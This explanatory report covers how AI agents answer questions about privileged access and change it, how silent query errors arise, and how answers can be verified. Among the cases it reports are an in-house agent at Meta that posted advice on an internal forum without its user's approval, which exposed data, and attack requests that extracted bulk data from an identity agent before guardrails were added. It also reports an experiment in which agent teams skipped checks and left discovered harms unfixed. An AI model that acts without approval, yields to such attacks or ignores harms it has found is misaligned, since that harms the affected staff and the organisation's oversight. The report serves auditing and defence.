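# Verifying and auditing AI agents that answer questions about privileged access and change it

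## Privileged access and what AI agents now do with it

Privileged access is permission to administer a computer system or reach its most sensitive data, beyond what ordinary users have. Someone with privileged access to a payroll database can change salaries and bank details, create new accounts, and sometimes switch off the logging that would record these actions. Organisations therefore try to keep the number of holders small, know who they are, and withdraw access when it is no longer needed. This is the core of identity governance, the part of IT security that sets who may do what in an organisation's systems and checks whether the systems match those rules.

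Several vendors now sell administrative agents for managing privileged access. These are AI models with tools that read and, in some products, change accounts, roles and permissions. An administrator types a question or an instruction in ordinary language, and the agent looks up the answer or, if the product allows it, makes the change. An incomplete answer can leave a former contractor in control of the payroll, and removing the wrong permission can lock out the only person able to restore it.

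### Accounts, groups and roles

*Enhance Identity Governance with Generative AI* (De Cesare, 2025), a master's thesis from the Politecnico di Torino, begins by distinguishing identities from accounts. An identity is a person, service or application that an organisation governs. An account is that identity's presence on one system, so a single employee may have a dozen. What an account can do depends on its entitlements, the smallest units of permission, such as membership of a directory group or the right to approve a payment in an accounting program. Large organisations have too many entitlements to assign individually, so administrators bundle them into roles with names that managers can understand, such as Payroll Administrator.

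A group is a named set of accounts. An administrator who gives a role to a group gives it to every member, including those who join later. Groups can also contain other groups, called nested groups. If the group Finance Systems holds the payroll role and contains the group Night Support, everyone in Night Support can administer the payroll, although the role's list of holders shows only "Finance Systems". A person's effective access is everything they can actually do, and finding it requires combining direct assignments with groups, inherited roles and exceptions.

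Role-based access control gives people permissions through roles. It is easy to read and audit, but De Cesare warns that the number of roles balloons without good management. Attribute-based access control grants permissions based on facts about the person and the situation. For example, a rule might give access to anyone in the Payroll department whose office is in Turin. When the HR system records a transfer, the access changes automatically. Such rules allow finer distinctions but are harder to validate, partly because there may be no list of who has access, and finding out means evaluating the rule against everyone. Many organisations use both.

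Least privilege means giving each identity only the permissions its work requires. Separation of duties splits a sensitive task so that nobody can complete it alone. For example, someone who can change an employee's bank details should not also be able to release salary payments.

Least privilege applies to time as well. An active role is in force now, while an eligible role can be switched on by its holder when needed, usually for a limited period and often after giving a reason or signing in again. While an eligible role is off, a thief with the holder's password still has to get through the activation step. To illustrate the danger of leaving powerful access on indefinitely, SC Media's *Identity at machine speed* cites Verizon's 2026 data breach report, which attributes 39% of breaches to credential abuse. Eligible roles also mean that "who has access?" has at least two defensible answers,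 because a person whose payroll role is eligible but switched off cannot administer anything now but may be able to a minute later.

### The work before AI

Administrators who wanted to know who could run the payroll database used to check by hand. In the administration console, a set of web pages for managing the system, they copied the names from the role's page, opened each group listed there and each group inside it, and looked for eligible users on a separate list. To learn who had used the role, they exported activity logs and matched them against the names. Those with the skill wrote scripts for all this. In a demonstration of Microsoft's AI product, a company presenter walked through the manual investigation of a compromised account, checking sign-in logs, then group memberships, then recent role assignments, and complained of already jumping between tabs. *What's New in AI for Security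 from Microsoft Entra?* (Rahul Prakash, 2025) lists the same chores: multiple dashboards, complex queries and sifting through logs. Both sources were promoting the AI alternative, but their description of the old routine is fair.

Changes went through a more formal process. In De Cesare's account, a request for access is first checked to see whether the person qualifies and whether the new permission would conflict with one they already hold. It then goes to the person's manager, the application's owner and, where the risk is high, a compliance team, and the system records each decision. Nobody touches the target system until then. The technical part, known as provisioning, has four phases: an event triggers it, the software packages the operations to perform, carries them out, and reads the target system again to check that the result matches the plan. That last step also exposes changes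 that somebody made outside the official channel. Many organisations handled such requests as help-desk tickets.

Access reviews were the last safeguard. Reviewers such as managers or application owners periodically go through each person's access and confirm or withdraw it, and a withdrawal then follows the same provisioning path as any other change. The weakness is the gap between reviews. As SC Media observes, approvals accumulate and access changes during that time, and a permission that becomes unnecessary the day after a review remains until the next one.

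The staff who did all this were short of time. *A Multi-Agent LLM Assistant for IAM* (2026), a thesis published by the university in Erlangen, describes access specialists who repeatedly answer the same questions when they should be working on access reviews or incidents. In Podell's interview *A day in the life with AI-powered identity security*, a product manager at SailPoint, a large vendor of identity-governance software, says that many of the company's customers come from general IT and are not governance experts. These conditions make a system that takes questions in plain words appealing.

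### What agents do now

Microsoft Entra is Microsoft's cloud service for accounts, sign-ins and roles, and administrators can use the AI assistant Security Copilot from a chat panel inside it. Microsoft (2025) moved Security Copilot in Entra from preview to general availability in July 2025, and Prakash announced support for questions about privileged roles that August. By 2026 Microsoft was including Security Copilot by default in its Microsoft 365 E5 and E7 subscriptions, according to Techzine's *Microsoft secures AI agents with Defender, Entra, and Purview*. This makes it available to many organisations that did not set out to buy an administrative agent.

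Microsoft's sample questions include who has an eligible assignment to a given role, who has an active one, and who approved or denied access in a past review. A companion Microsoft guide has separate questions for a user's roles, transitive roles (those the user holds indirectly, such as through a group), eligible roles and scheduled roles. An administrator who asks only one of these may well get a correct answer that covers only part of the user's effective access. Microsoft also cautions that the generated content might be incorrect.

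Copilot can also change access, though all the write actions Microsoft lists for privileged roles affect only the user's own access. A user who gets an access-denied message can describe the task in the chat. Microsoft says Copilot then identifies the least privileged role that would allow the task, checks whether the user is eligible for it, and activates it. The user can later tell Copilot to deactivate the role or roll back an accidental activation. Asking about privileged assignments requires an administrative or reading role such as Security Reader, but activating a role does not, presumably because the user's eligibility already supplies the permission.

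Microsoft also offers a service, the Microsoft MCP Server for Enterprise, for agents that other companies build. It uses the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting AI models to tools. An agent can use the server to turn a question such as "Which users didn't sign in last month?" into a request to the directory, and Microsoft says the server shows the underlying call. The agent can read only what the user's own privileges allow. The server was still a read-only preview in August 2026, according to Entra Diff's *Howto Analyze Provisioning Logs* (2026), a page that tracks changes to Microsoft's documentation.

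De Cesare worked with the security consultancy Spike Reply to build an agent that can act on other people's access. It connects a language model to SailPoint's governance platform. At each turn the model chooses a tool, and an MCP server determines which SailPoint operations that tool may invoke and with which parameters. Ordinary employees can use the agent only for their own accounts, while help-desk staff can use it to look up other identities, request access for them, create roles and close tickets. De Cesare also added a filter on incoming text, a final check before each operation, and a mechanism that replaces personal data with made-up tokens before the model receives it.

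The functional test had 100 scenarios, 20 for each of five tasks: obtaining missing access, matching a colleague's access, resolving a ticket, creating an object such as an access profile, and listing users or roles. Half the scenarios used the employee profile and half the help-desk profile. The agent ran on gpt-4.1-mini, a small OpenAI model now several generations behind, in a demonstration system with invented identities. It succeeded in all 100 scenarios, with average response times between 6 and 28 seconds depending on the task.

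De Cesare computed that success rate from the agent's final reply, which passed if it confirmed the action or correctly explained why the user's role did not permit it. In the creation scenarios the agent made 0.4 tool calls on average, so more than half of those runs counted as successes without any operation on SailPoint. Many of these were probably proper refusals, since employees are not allowed to create such objects. Separate measures of tool choice and of the path through the software also showed no problems. Still, a reply confirming a change is weaker evidence than a fresh reading of the target system, which is the last step of the provisioning process in De Cesare's background chapter. None of the five tasks was specifically about removing access.

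In a security test, De Cesare sent the agent 599 requests drawn from an attack collection, once with the added guardrails and once without. The guardrails reduced the attack success rate from 8% to zero. The successful attacks obtained bulk listings of data, but none gained higher privileges. De Cesare notes that the attacks were automatic and that no human adversary adapted to the agent's replies. The agent could also mistake an ordinary request to create a ticket for a request to resolve it when the user did not mark which sentence was the ticket's description. De Cesare leaves to future work a step that would show a structured summary of a high-impact change, such as a mass revocation, and wait for confirmation.

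Vendors already advertise products that remove access. Help Net Security's *SailPoint adds AI agent discovery, temporary access and compliance automation* (2026) reports SailPoint's claim that its new product continuously detects dormant accounts and hidden administrators, then revokes access either at one click or automatically under a policy. The announcement gives no error rate for the detection. Other vendors advertised comparable products in 2026. Veza offers agents for permission searches and access reviews (Help Net Security, *Veza expands platform with AI Access Agents for enterprise identity governance*), and BeyondTrust lets users ask about hidden privileges in plain language (Help Net Security, *BeyondTrust advances AI-native identity security with PathfinderAI and MCP Server*). Oleria (2026) says its product answers identity questions and acts on them in the same place.

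### The payroll example

From here on, this report uses an invented example in which sixteen identities can administer a company's payroll database. An administrator tells the agent, "Remove everyone who hasn't used their payroll admin access in the last 90 days."

Eight of the sixteen identities hold the payroll role directly, five hold it through a nested group, and three are eligible for it. One of the eight direct holders is an emergency account, which the company intends to use only if normal sign-in fails. Over the past 90 days, three direct holders (including the emergency account), two group members and one eligible user have not used their access.

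| How the identity holds the role | Identities | Unused for 90 days | Should lose access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Directly | 8 | 3 | 2 |
| Through a nested group | 5 | 2 | 2 |
| As an eligible role | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Total | 16 | 6 | 5 |

Six identities match the literal wording of the request, but only five should be removed. The sixth is the account the company most needs to keep. The administrator did not mention it, and it looks the same as a forgotten account in the usage data alone.

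### From question to review

Nine steps lead from the administrator's sentence to a payroll database with five fewer administrators. The harness does part of this work. It is the ordinary software around the model that builds the model's prompts, runs its tool calls and can write records. A tool call is a single structured command, with named arguments, that the agent sends to another system.

| Step | What happens | In the payroll case |
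|---|---|---|
| Question | The administrator states a wish in plain language | "Remove everyone who hasn't used…" |
| Access query | The agent writes a machine-readable query about access, and the harness runs it | A search for holders of the role and their last use |
| Answer | The agent turns the returned data into a reply | Six unused identities, with the emergency account marked |
| Proposed change | The agent sets out the exact, structured change before anything runs | Five removals, each with the identity and the way it holds the role |
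| Rule check | Ordinary code tests the proposed change against written policy, with no AI judgement in the decision | A rule rejects any list that contains the emergency account |
| Approval | A named person consents, on record, to this specific change | The payroll system's owner accepts the five removals |
| Execution | The harness sends the tool calls to the target system | Five identities lose the role |
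| Audit record | The harness stores what happened, who did it, on whose behalf, on what basis and with whose approval | Entries that link each removal to the request and the approval |
| Review | Someone later examines what the agent did | An auditor compares the entries with the database |

Most of this predates AI. Policy checks, approvals and stored decisions are all part of the older process that De Cesare describes, and an organisation that already runs them well has much of what it needs. What's new is that a language model writes the query and drafts the change, which an administrator or a tested script used to do. Products differ in how many of the nine steps they include. A read-only service stops at the answer, while automatic enforcement under a standing policy may skip approval of individual changes.

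Each step takes the previous step's output as its input, so later checks can miss an early error. If the query misses the nested group, the agent will propose three removals instead of five. Those three may break no rule, the owner may approve them in good faith, and the audit record will describe them accurately, but two people who should have lost access to the payroll will keep it.

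## How a plain-language question becomes an answer, and where errors enter

Before the payroll agent proposes removing anyone's access, it must find out who has not used theirs for 90 days. It interprets the question, matches the names in it to identities, and chooses which data to read. It then writes an access query, which the harness runs, and summarises the returned rows in a reply. Any of these steps can introduce a silent error, which is a wrong answer that looks plausible and raises no error message.

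### What the question means

When an administrator asks an agent to remove everyone who "hasn't used" their payroll access, "used" could mean signing in to the company network, opening the payroll database, or making a change that only an administrator can make. Someone who opens the database every morning to read a report is active under the second meaning but inactive under the third. The administrator probably has one meaning in mind, and the agent will also choose one but may not mention the others.

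*An Iterative LangGraph Agent for Text-to-SQL* (Rao, Swarnakar and Syed, 2026) describes errors of this kind in an agent that answers questions about Chicago's crime records. In two cases, the query ran normally but the agent's answer differed from the reference answer, which the test's makers treat as correct. One question asked how many districts had reported at least one crime in each year. The agent gave a single overall figure, while the reference answer had a count for every year. The other question was about districts with zero homicides. The agent reported 23, and the reference answer had 4.

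Access data also distinguishes active roles from eligible ones. If the agent takes "access" to mean only active roles, it never checks the three eligible payroll identities, and the one that has not used the role in 90 days can still activate it.

### Which identities and which data

Names don't reliably identify people. *LEGION* (2026), a benchmark for agents that investigate security incidents, includes a simulated version of Entra with a tool that looks up a user by ID, email address or display name. Two employees can share a display name, so an agent that searches for one and accepts the first match may report on the wrong person. An agent can also confuse roles with similar names, such as Payroll Administrator and Payroll Data Admin.

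Answering gets harder when one person has accounts on several systems. *Cross-Vendor Sola ISPM Benchmark* (Yavin, Engelberg and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an email address in Okta, a widely used sign-in service, and a role named JDoe-Dev in Amazon's cloud. Both may belong to the same J. Doe, but the systems share no identifier, so the agent has to infer the link. If it misses the link, it may count the person's activity under one account and call the other dormant.

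The list of people who hold a role and the record of who used it are usually separate data sources. *LEGION* has separate tools for group members, sign-ins and account changes. The sign-in events include the applications a person opened, which would show that someone reached the payroll system but not what they did there. The tool for group members returns "all members" of a group, but its short description doesn't specify whether that includes members of nested groups.

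Agents often read a copy of the data instead of the system itself, because a copy is faster to search and easier to combine with other sources. The database in the Chicago study refreshes weekly, so its contents can be seven days old. That delay matters little for crime statistics, but in a week-old copy of access records, someone who received the payroll role on Monday may not be listed as having it until the following week, and someone who used the role yesterday for the first time in months still looks dormant.

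Usage logs can also have gaps. If the company keeps only 30 days of logs, the agent can't tell an administrator who last worked in the payroll database 45 days ago from one who has never opened it. If the database stopped sending its logs for a while, everybody looks inactive for that period. An agent that treats a missing record as proof of no use will recommend removing access from people who need it.

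### The payroll query

Many agents write their queries in SQL, the standard language for questioning databases. Here is one that an agent might plausibly write for the payroll request:

```sql
SELECT r.holder
FROM role_assignments r
LEFT JOIN payroll_admin_log l ON l.account = r.holder
WHERE r.role = 'Payroll Administrator'
  AND r.holder_type = 'user'
GROUP BY r.holder
HAVING MAX(l.used_at) < CURRENT_DATE - 90
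    OR MAX(l.used_at) IS NULL;
```

The query takes the holders of the role from the assignments table, attaches each holder's entries in the usage log, and keeps those whose latest use is more than 90 days old or who have no entries. It correctly uses LEFT JOIN, because an ordinary JOIN would drop the people who have never used the role and so have no log entries. However, the line that restricts holders to users discards the group through which five people hold the role. This restriction looks sensible because the administrator asked about people. The query also misses the eligible users, who are in another table that it doesn't read.

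The query returns three of the eight direct holders. Two are people who should lose access, and the third is the emergency account. The query misses the two dormant group members and the dormant eligible user.

Precision is the share of returned names that are correct, here 2/3. Recall is the share of correct names that the query returned, here 2/5, because five identities should lose access and the query found two of them. The database reports no error because the query ran as written.

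| What the query reads | Names returned | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct assignments | 3 | 2/3 | 2/5 |
| Direct assignments and eligible roles | 4 | 3/4 | 3/5 |
| Direct assignments and nested groups | 5 | 4/5 | 4/5 |
| All three | 6 | 5/6 | 5/5 |

Low precision means the wrong people lose access, and low recall means people keep access they should have lost. The third row has five names, which is the correct number of removals, but it includes the emergency account and omits the dormant eligible user, so an administrator who checks only the count will miss both errors. Even the complete query returns the emergency account, so the agent needs another source, such as a list of protected accounts, to exclude it.

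Nested groups are difficult because the query has to keep opening groups until none are left. In *ESQ-Bench*, Mishra, Chukkapalli and Naik (2026) tested a similar operation with questions about organisation charts and account trees in synthetic company databases. GPT-4o, a 2024 model, got none of these hierarchy questions right in the databases of about 50 tables, counting only queries that ran. It got 86.7% right in the largest databases, which had about 170 tables, but the prompt for those explicitly pointed to the database command for walking through a hierarchy. The questions also differed between the two sets, so the hint may not explain the whole gap, but telling an agent how groups nest takes little effort.

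Graph databases, which store accounts, groups and permissions as points joined by links, are built for following such chains, but the queries are still difficult to write. *Construction and Natural Language Querying of a Cybersecurity Knowledge Graph* (2026) concludes that plain-language querying suits exploration and simple lookups, while handwritten queries remain more reliable for questions that cross several links.

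### From rows to a reply

Even a correct query can lead to a wrong answer if the agent sees only part of the result. Many systems return long results in pages, and the harness must request each one. If the page size is ten and the harness stops after the first page, the agent sees only ten of the sixteen payroll identities. A truncated list of holders hides people who should lose access. Cutting a usage log short can instead make active users look dormant. The sign-in tool in *LEGION*, for example, accepts a limit on the number of events, and one busy user's sign-ins could use up that limit and leave out colleagues who worked yesterday.

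The agent in the Chicago study retrieves the full result but passes only the first ten rows to the model that writes the reply, although reference results in that study had up to 77 rows. In Microsoft Entra, when a prompt returns more than ten items, Security Copilot can open the complete list in a grid, along with the address of the underlying request. The feature is in preview and covers only simple, single-step prompts, so a question that combines role holders with their usage would presumably get only a chat summary.

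Summaries can also corrupt individual values. Rao and colleagues looked at 849 answers that gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model, gave after a query returned a single whole number of at least 1,000. Only 47% of the answers repeated the number exactly. In one case the query returned 2,158,897 arrests and the answer gave 2,158,806.

The 47% average combines two very different periods. In the earlier runs, about 20% of the answers copied the number correctly. In the later runs all 289 did, although nobody had changed the agent's code. Rao and colleagues suggest that the hosting company may have changed how it served the model, but they could not confirm this. The average is therefore a poor forecast for any other agent. Access questions also tend to have small numbers as answers, which the study did not count. Account identifiers are a closer parallel, because they are often long strings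 in which one wrong character points to a different account or to none. A harness can avoid copying errors by inserting names and identifiers into the reply directly from the query result.

### Error rates on questions about access

Two benchmarks of questions about identities and permissions come from Sola Security, which sells the agent it tested. Both use a live business environment, so the agent had to deal with real accounts.

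In the first, *Sola-Visibility-ISPM* (Engelberg, Koutsyi and colleagues, 2026) put 77 questions about Amazon's cloud, Okta and Google Workspace to the agent. Five security experts graded the answers as right, partly right or wrong. The agent was fully right on 77% of the questions. It was fully right on 90% of 39 questions about security settings in Amazon's cloud, 64% of 14 questions about the inventory of identities, and 50% of 10 questions about Okta.

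The second benchmark, published in June 2026, is harder and closer to the payroll case. Yavin and colleagues wrote 50 questions that require combining data from eight platforms, including Microsoft's directory and an HR system. Two of the questions ask for users inactive for 90 days. The best model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered 30 questions fully correctly and 18 partly, and got two wrong. Its average score was 0.78, and the other three models scored between 0.69 and 0.76.

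Yavin and colleagues also scored the overall verdict separately, such as whether any departed employee still has access, and Opus 4.8 reached 0.94. It usually detected that a problem existed but then failed to list all the identities and evidence involved. The incomplete payroll query fails in the same way. It correctly shows that some payroll access is unused, which would be enough for a report to management, but its results can't serve as a list of people whose access should be removed.

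The agent did much better when it had a description of the data. With no description, Opus 4.8 answered 44% of the questions fully correctly. With a list of tables and columns, a map of how accounts on different platforms correspond, and some example queries, it answered 60% fully correctly, and complete failures fell from 28% to 4%. Across the models, the agent also needed about 70% fewer exploratory queries.

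The second benchmark's scores deserve some caution because two AI models graded the answers. In the first benchmark, which used both AI and human graders, the AI graders gave an average of 0.83 on the Okta questions and the experts gave 0.65, while on Google Workspace the AI graders gave 0.54 and the experts 0.75. The graders in the second benchmark had reference answers, which should have made them more reliable. A larger limitation for this report is that none of the 50 questions mentions nested groups or eligible roles.

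An older benchmark, OrgAccess (2025), tests whether a model can apply access rules in an invented organisation, not whether an agent can find the relevant accounts in a live directory. According to *Role-Conditioned Refusals* (2025), even GPT-4.1 struggled on OrgAccess when several rules interacted.

### What general database tests add

Researchers have studied questions about ordinary databases far more than questions about access, and their results help show which safeguards catch which errors. Rao and colleagues built two versions of the Chicago agent. The simple version wrote a query and ran it. The full version added a filter to reject irrelevant questions and a validator to test each query before running it. If the test failed, the validator returned the error message to the model for another attempt. Each version answered 96 questions five times under each of four prompts.

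All 160 queries that failed the validator's test passed after a retry, so every query the full version produced could run. But in every configuration of both versions, an average of 4 to 6.4 questions per run had a query that ran and returned a wrong result. The validator could not catch these errors because it checked only whether the database could execute the query.

The simple version improved most when the prompt included rules about the database's column names, dates and links between tables. Its accuracy rose from 62.1% to 93.1%, as measured partly by an AI judge whose decisions nobody audited. Adding worked examples did not improve it further. Most of the initial failures came from a quirk in how this database handles capital letters, so other systems may benefit less.

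The relevance filter, on the other hand, did harm by rejecting the same eight legitimate questions in every run. It rejected seven of them because they contained none of the phrases it checked for, such as "how many" or "list". It would probably also have rejected "Which accounts can administer the payroll?" The user can at least see this kind of error and rephrase the question.

Other tests show the same gap between queries that run and queries that are right. *AptMQL-Bench* (2026) uses MongoDB, a database that stores documents instead of tables. About 98.5% of the Claude models' queries ran, but the strongest of those models, Opus 4.5, was right on 57% of the questions, or 70% when it also received notes explaining the terms. In *ESQ-Bench*, 170 of GPT-4o's 243 failures were queries that returned wrong results. Accuracy also fell as the databases grew. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was right on 87%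 of all questions about databases with ten tables, 65% at about 50 tables, and 55% at about 170.

A query can also give the right answer by luck. Mishra and colleagues use the term silent semantic divergence for a query that returns the correct rows from the test data but would return wrong ones from different data. The payroll query above is an example, because it is right about groups only until somebody assigns the role through one. A test on a small, tidy directory with no such assignment would not reveal the fault.

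How common this is remains unknown. Mishra and colleagues report rates above 90% among GPT-4o's passing queries, but they count any passing query whose text differs from the reference query, even though there are usually many correct ways to write one. They also included four questions designed to expose the problem and confirmed no cases of it.

Most of these models have successors. The industry-analyst site AIMultiple tested 83 models on database questions, including several released in late 2026. Claude Opus 5.5 was right on 87.8%, Claude Fable 5.2 on 86.4%, Gemini 4 Argon on 78.6% and GPT-6.1 Sol on 65.1%. These scores exclude questions where the model chose the wrong database, an error that matters in access work. The ranking is rough because each model was therefore scored on a somewhat different set of questions, and some ran in different software. Even the best model got about one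 answer in eight wrong after choosing the right database.

### Errors in the benchmarks themselves

All these percentages depend on the reference answers being correct, and often they are not. *Pervasive Annotation Errors Break Text-to-SQL Benchmarks and Leaderboards* (Jin, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reports an audit of two of the field's standard tests, BIRD and Spider 2.0-Snow. An AI agent flagged suspicious examples, and human experts checked each one and then looked for similar cases. They found errors in 52.8% of a standard subset of BIRD and in 62.8% of the 121 Spider 2.0-Snow examples with public reference queries.

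Some errors were plain mistakes. One BIRD question is about enrolment in grades 1 through 12, but its reference query uses a column that also includes kindergarten. The audit also counted questions as errors if they were too ambiguous to have a single right answer.

To measure the effect, Jin and colleagues corrected a sample of 100 BIRD examples and tested 16 agents again. Their scores changed by −7% to +31% in relative terms, and some agents moved up or down by nine places. CHESS rose from 62% to 81% and from seventh place to first. A low published score may therefore partly reflect bad reference answers. This probably applies to *AptMQL-Bench*, which draws on BIRD.

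High scores are uncertain too, since an agent can usually match a wrong reference answer only by making the same mistake. The top entry on the Spider 2.0-Snow leaderboard, run by the research group XLANG Lab, scores 90.31. The benchmark's makers updated the reference queries in October 2025, after the version that Jin and colleagues audited, so the audit's error rate may not apply directly to that score.

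The reference answer to the payroll request could list six names, following the literal wording, or five, following what the company needs. The same agent could therefore pass or fail depending on who wrote the test. Before an organisation measures its own agent, it has to decide what counts as use, whether eligible roles count as access, and which accounts are exempt.

Published results only partly apply to access questions. Two findings should hold for any data: a valid query can return wrong rows, and describing the data to the model helps. The percentages carry over less well, because many database questions ask for a single number or a short ranking, whereas a removal request needs a complete list with no wrong names. Some access agents also choose from ready-made tools instead of writing free-form SQL. This prevents misspelt column names, but if the tool for listing group members ignores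 nested groups, every answer that relies on it will have the same gap.

Test results can also depend on the choice of questions. *A Human-in-the-Loop, LLM-Centered Architecture for Knowledge-Graph Question Answering* (2026) tested models on nine questions designed for the study, then on five that domain experts had written about a different graph. OpenAI's o3-mini answered all nine of the first set correctly but only three of the second. The sets are small, but the result is a reason to test an access agent on questions the company's own administrators have asked, with answers someone has worked out by hand from the directory.

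## Checking an answer before acting on it

In March 2026 a Meta employee followed technical advice that an AI agent had posted on an internal forum. For about two hours afterwards, staff could see company and user data they were not authorised to view.

The Information first reported the incident, drawing on internal messages and an incident report. It said that a software engineer at Meta had used an in-house agent to analyse a colleague's question, and that the agent posted its reply on the forum without the engineer's approval. The Decoder's *A rogue AI agent caused a serious security incident at Meta* adds that a second employee acted on the reply. Meta classed the incident as Sev 1, its second-highest severity level.

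Meta confirmed the incident but denied that anyone had mishandled user data, according to The Verge's *A rogue AI led to a serious security incident at Meta* (2026). Meta spokesperson Tracy Clayton said that the agent had only answered a question, that a human could have given the same bad advice, and that a footer identified the reply as automated. Clayton also said that other checks by the engineer who followed the advice would have prevented the exposure. The Verge objected that a human might have tested the advice before sharing it.

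The footer identified the source of the advice but didn't help anyone judge whether it was correct, though Clayton is right that people also post bad advice. The head of an AI safety company points out in ITPro's *Meta engineer trusted advice from an AI agent* that the agent needed no privileged access to cause harm. So a company that gives its payroll agent read-only access still has to check the agent's list of dormant administrators before anyone acts on it.

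### Showing the query

One way for an administrator to check an answer is to look at how the agent got it. Entra's full-list view shows the address of the request to Microsoft Graph, the interface through which programs read the directory. But the version Microsoft documented in May 2026 does not cover multi-step questions such as the payroll request, so this check is unavailable where errors are more likely.

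An administrator who can see the query can catch errors such as a wrong role with a similar name or a limit of 30 days instead of 90. One who reads SQL might also notice the line that discards groups in the earlier payroll query, but would find it harder to notice that the query never mentions the table of eligible roles.

Some errors come from the data and can't be seen by reading the query. Venkat and Anjali (2026), in *Does a Governed Confidence Score Know When a Text-to-SQL Answer Is Right?*, describe a question about how many sites in one state hold a certain chemical. The obvious query counts the rows whose location column names that state and returns 2. The true answer is 213, because the organisation stopped filling in that column years ago and now records the state in the site's identifier. The example is illustrative, but they say it is based on cases met in practice. A directory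 with an abandoned "last used" column would produce the same kind of error.

Experts overlook mistakes in short queries too. *SPOTIT* (Klopfenstein, He and colleagues, 2025) reports one in a human-written reference query from BIRD, the database benchmark whose errors the previous section described. The query should exclude patients with either of two normal test results, but its condition is `rnp != '-' OR '+-'`. The database treats the second half as false, so the query excludes only one of the two results.

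### Testing the query on different data

The faulty patient query and a correct one return the same date of birth from the benchmark's database, so an ordinary test cannot distinguish them. Klopfenstein and colleagues built SpotIt, a program that takes two queries and searches for a small database on which their results differ.

Ten systems had produced queries that matched BIRD's reference answers. For each of these queries, SpotIt searched for another database on which the query and BIRD's reference query gave different results. The systems' accuracy fell by 10 to 14 percentage points when only the queries that still matched after this search were counted. SpotIt found such a database for 207 of the top-ranked system's queries. When it found one, it took less than four seconds on average.

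Many of these differences came from wrong reference queries or ambiguous questions. In a sample of 50 differences from the top-ranked system, the reference query was wrong in more than half, the system's query was wrong in 26%, and the question was ambiguous in 10%. On 36 questions, all ten systems' answers differed from the reference, but the systems were wrong on only two of them.

SpotIt searched only databases with up to five rows per table and could not handle every SQL feature, so finding no difference does not prove that two queries are equivalent. It also needs a reference query to compare against, which a new question from an administrator does not have. For recurring questions, a company could keep hand-checked queries and compare the agent's queries with them.

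A simpler form of the same idea is to test the query on a small invented directory with one direct holder of the payroll role, one holder through a nested group, one eligible user and one emergency account, all dormant. The earlier payroll query would miss two of the four, and the error would be easy to see.

### Asking several times

A harness can ask the model the same question several times and measure how often the queries or their results match, which researchers call self-consistency. *Reimagining Text-to-SQL* (2026), a survey, groups this method with asking the model to state its confidence. It describes two other families of methods, one based on the probabilities the model assigned to the words of its query and the other on signals from running the query.

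In *What Predicts Correctness in Text-to-SQL?*, Richardson (2026) compared many of these signals. GPT-4o-mini, a small 2024 model, wrote eight queries for each of 800 BIRD questions about eight databases. Richardson counted the most frequent query for each question as correct if it returned the same result as the reference query. By that standard, 45.1% were correct: 54.4% on questions BIRD labels simple, 33.2% on moderate ones and 28.7% on challenging ones.

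A useful signal should give correct queries higher scores than incorrect ones. Richardson measured this with AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen correct query scores higher than a randomly chosen incorrect one. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is a perfect ranking.

| Signal | AUROC |
|---|---|
| The query runs and returns rows | 0.50 |
| The samples return the same result | 0.61 |
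| The model's own probability for its query | 0.67 |
| The samples are identical queries | 0.68 |
| GPT-4o-mini as verifier | 0.72 |
| GPT-4o as verifier | 0.77 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 as verifier | 0.78 |
| GPT-4o and Claude combined | 0.82 |

The fact that a query ran and returned rows was no evidence that it was correct. Agreement between samples was some evidence, but it was less reliable on simple queries. Richardson separated out the 575 questions whose reference queries had no arithmetic, grouping, conditional logic or nested subqueries. On these, agreement scored 0.64 and GPT-4o as verifier scored 0.76. On the other 225, agreement scored 0.69.

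A model often repeats the same mistake on a simple question, so all eight samples agree and the agreement score is high even though the answer is wrong. For example, "Who can administer the payroll?" looks like a simple question, and a model that forgets eligible roles once will probably forget them in all eight samples. On a query that needs nesting, a confused model tends to produce visibly different attempts.

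### Asking a second model

A verifier is a model that receives the question, the database's structure and the finished query, and judges whether the query answers the question. In Richardson's study, it did better than agreement because it could examine the logic. On queries with arithmetic, it scored 0.81 and agreement scored 0.72. It did worse only on queries with grouping, where it scored 0.61 and agreement scored 0.65. The study had only 69 grouping queries, but the result is relevant to the payroll query, which uses grouping to find each person's latest use.

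GPT-4o and Claude made different mistakes as verifiers, so combining them helped. Asking GPT-4o-mini to review and revise its own queries helped much less, raising accuracy from 45.1% to 46.8%, while the model's average stated confidence was 97%.

Richardson also trained smaller verifiers on labelled queries. They scored about 0.77 to 0.80 on databases seen in training and about 0.66 on new ones. A company with a stable directory and a stock of checked answers could train its own verifier, but it should not expect one trained on another company's data to work as well.

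Venkat and Anjali tested a newer model, GPT-5.1, and got results less favourable to verifiers. They drew five answers per question on BIRD and on Spider, an older and easier benchmark. A GPT-5 mini judge that listed faults in each answer ranked the answers less well than agreement among the five did. Asking GPT-5.1 for the probability that its own answer was right worked better than agreement on Spider but not on BIRD.

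The two studies used different models, prompts and definitions of correctness, so their scores aren't directly comparable. Richardson's labels also carry over the errors in BIRD's reference queries. But both studies found it useful to use models from different companies. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered each Spider question once, its result differed from GPT-5.1's on 28% of them. GPT-5.1 was right on 81% of those questions, compared with 92.6% of all the questions. Disagreement between two companies' models is therefore a reason to recheck the original answer, though it will usually be right.

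These checks add expense and delay. Generating five answers uses about five times as many tokens (the units of text that AI companies charge for) as generating one. In Venkat and Anjali's BIRD test, the typical wait was 18 seconds with all five running at once. That delay is minor before removing someone's access but annoying for casual questions.

Agents could also work in a team and review one another's work. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) tested this with five Claude models. One task was to build a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases, but the cost limit made this impossible, so the agents had to choose between meeting the safety target and staying within the limit.

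Teams of one manager and eight coders chose less safely than single agents. With Mythos Preview, the most capable model tested, the teams' programs caught 59 percentage points fewer cases than the single agents' programs. With Sonnet 4.6, the gap was about one point. Srinivasan and colleagues then added reviewers in three arrangements: a separate reviewer for each coder, coders reviewing one another, and review by the manager. They tested each arrangement with ordinary instructions and with instructions to consider the safety of the whole system. None of these reliably closed the gap.

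The cause was largely diffusion of responsibility. Agents in teams kept to their own part of the work, ran the finished program less often, and were less likely to fix harms they discovered. The most reliable remedy was to combine a written safety specification with one agent that was responsible for the whole system and could change any part of it.

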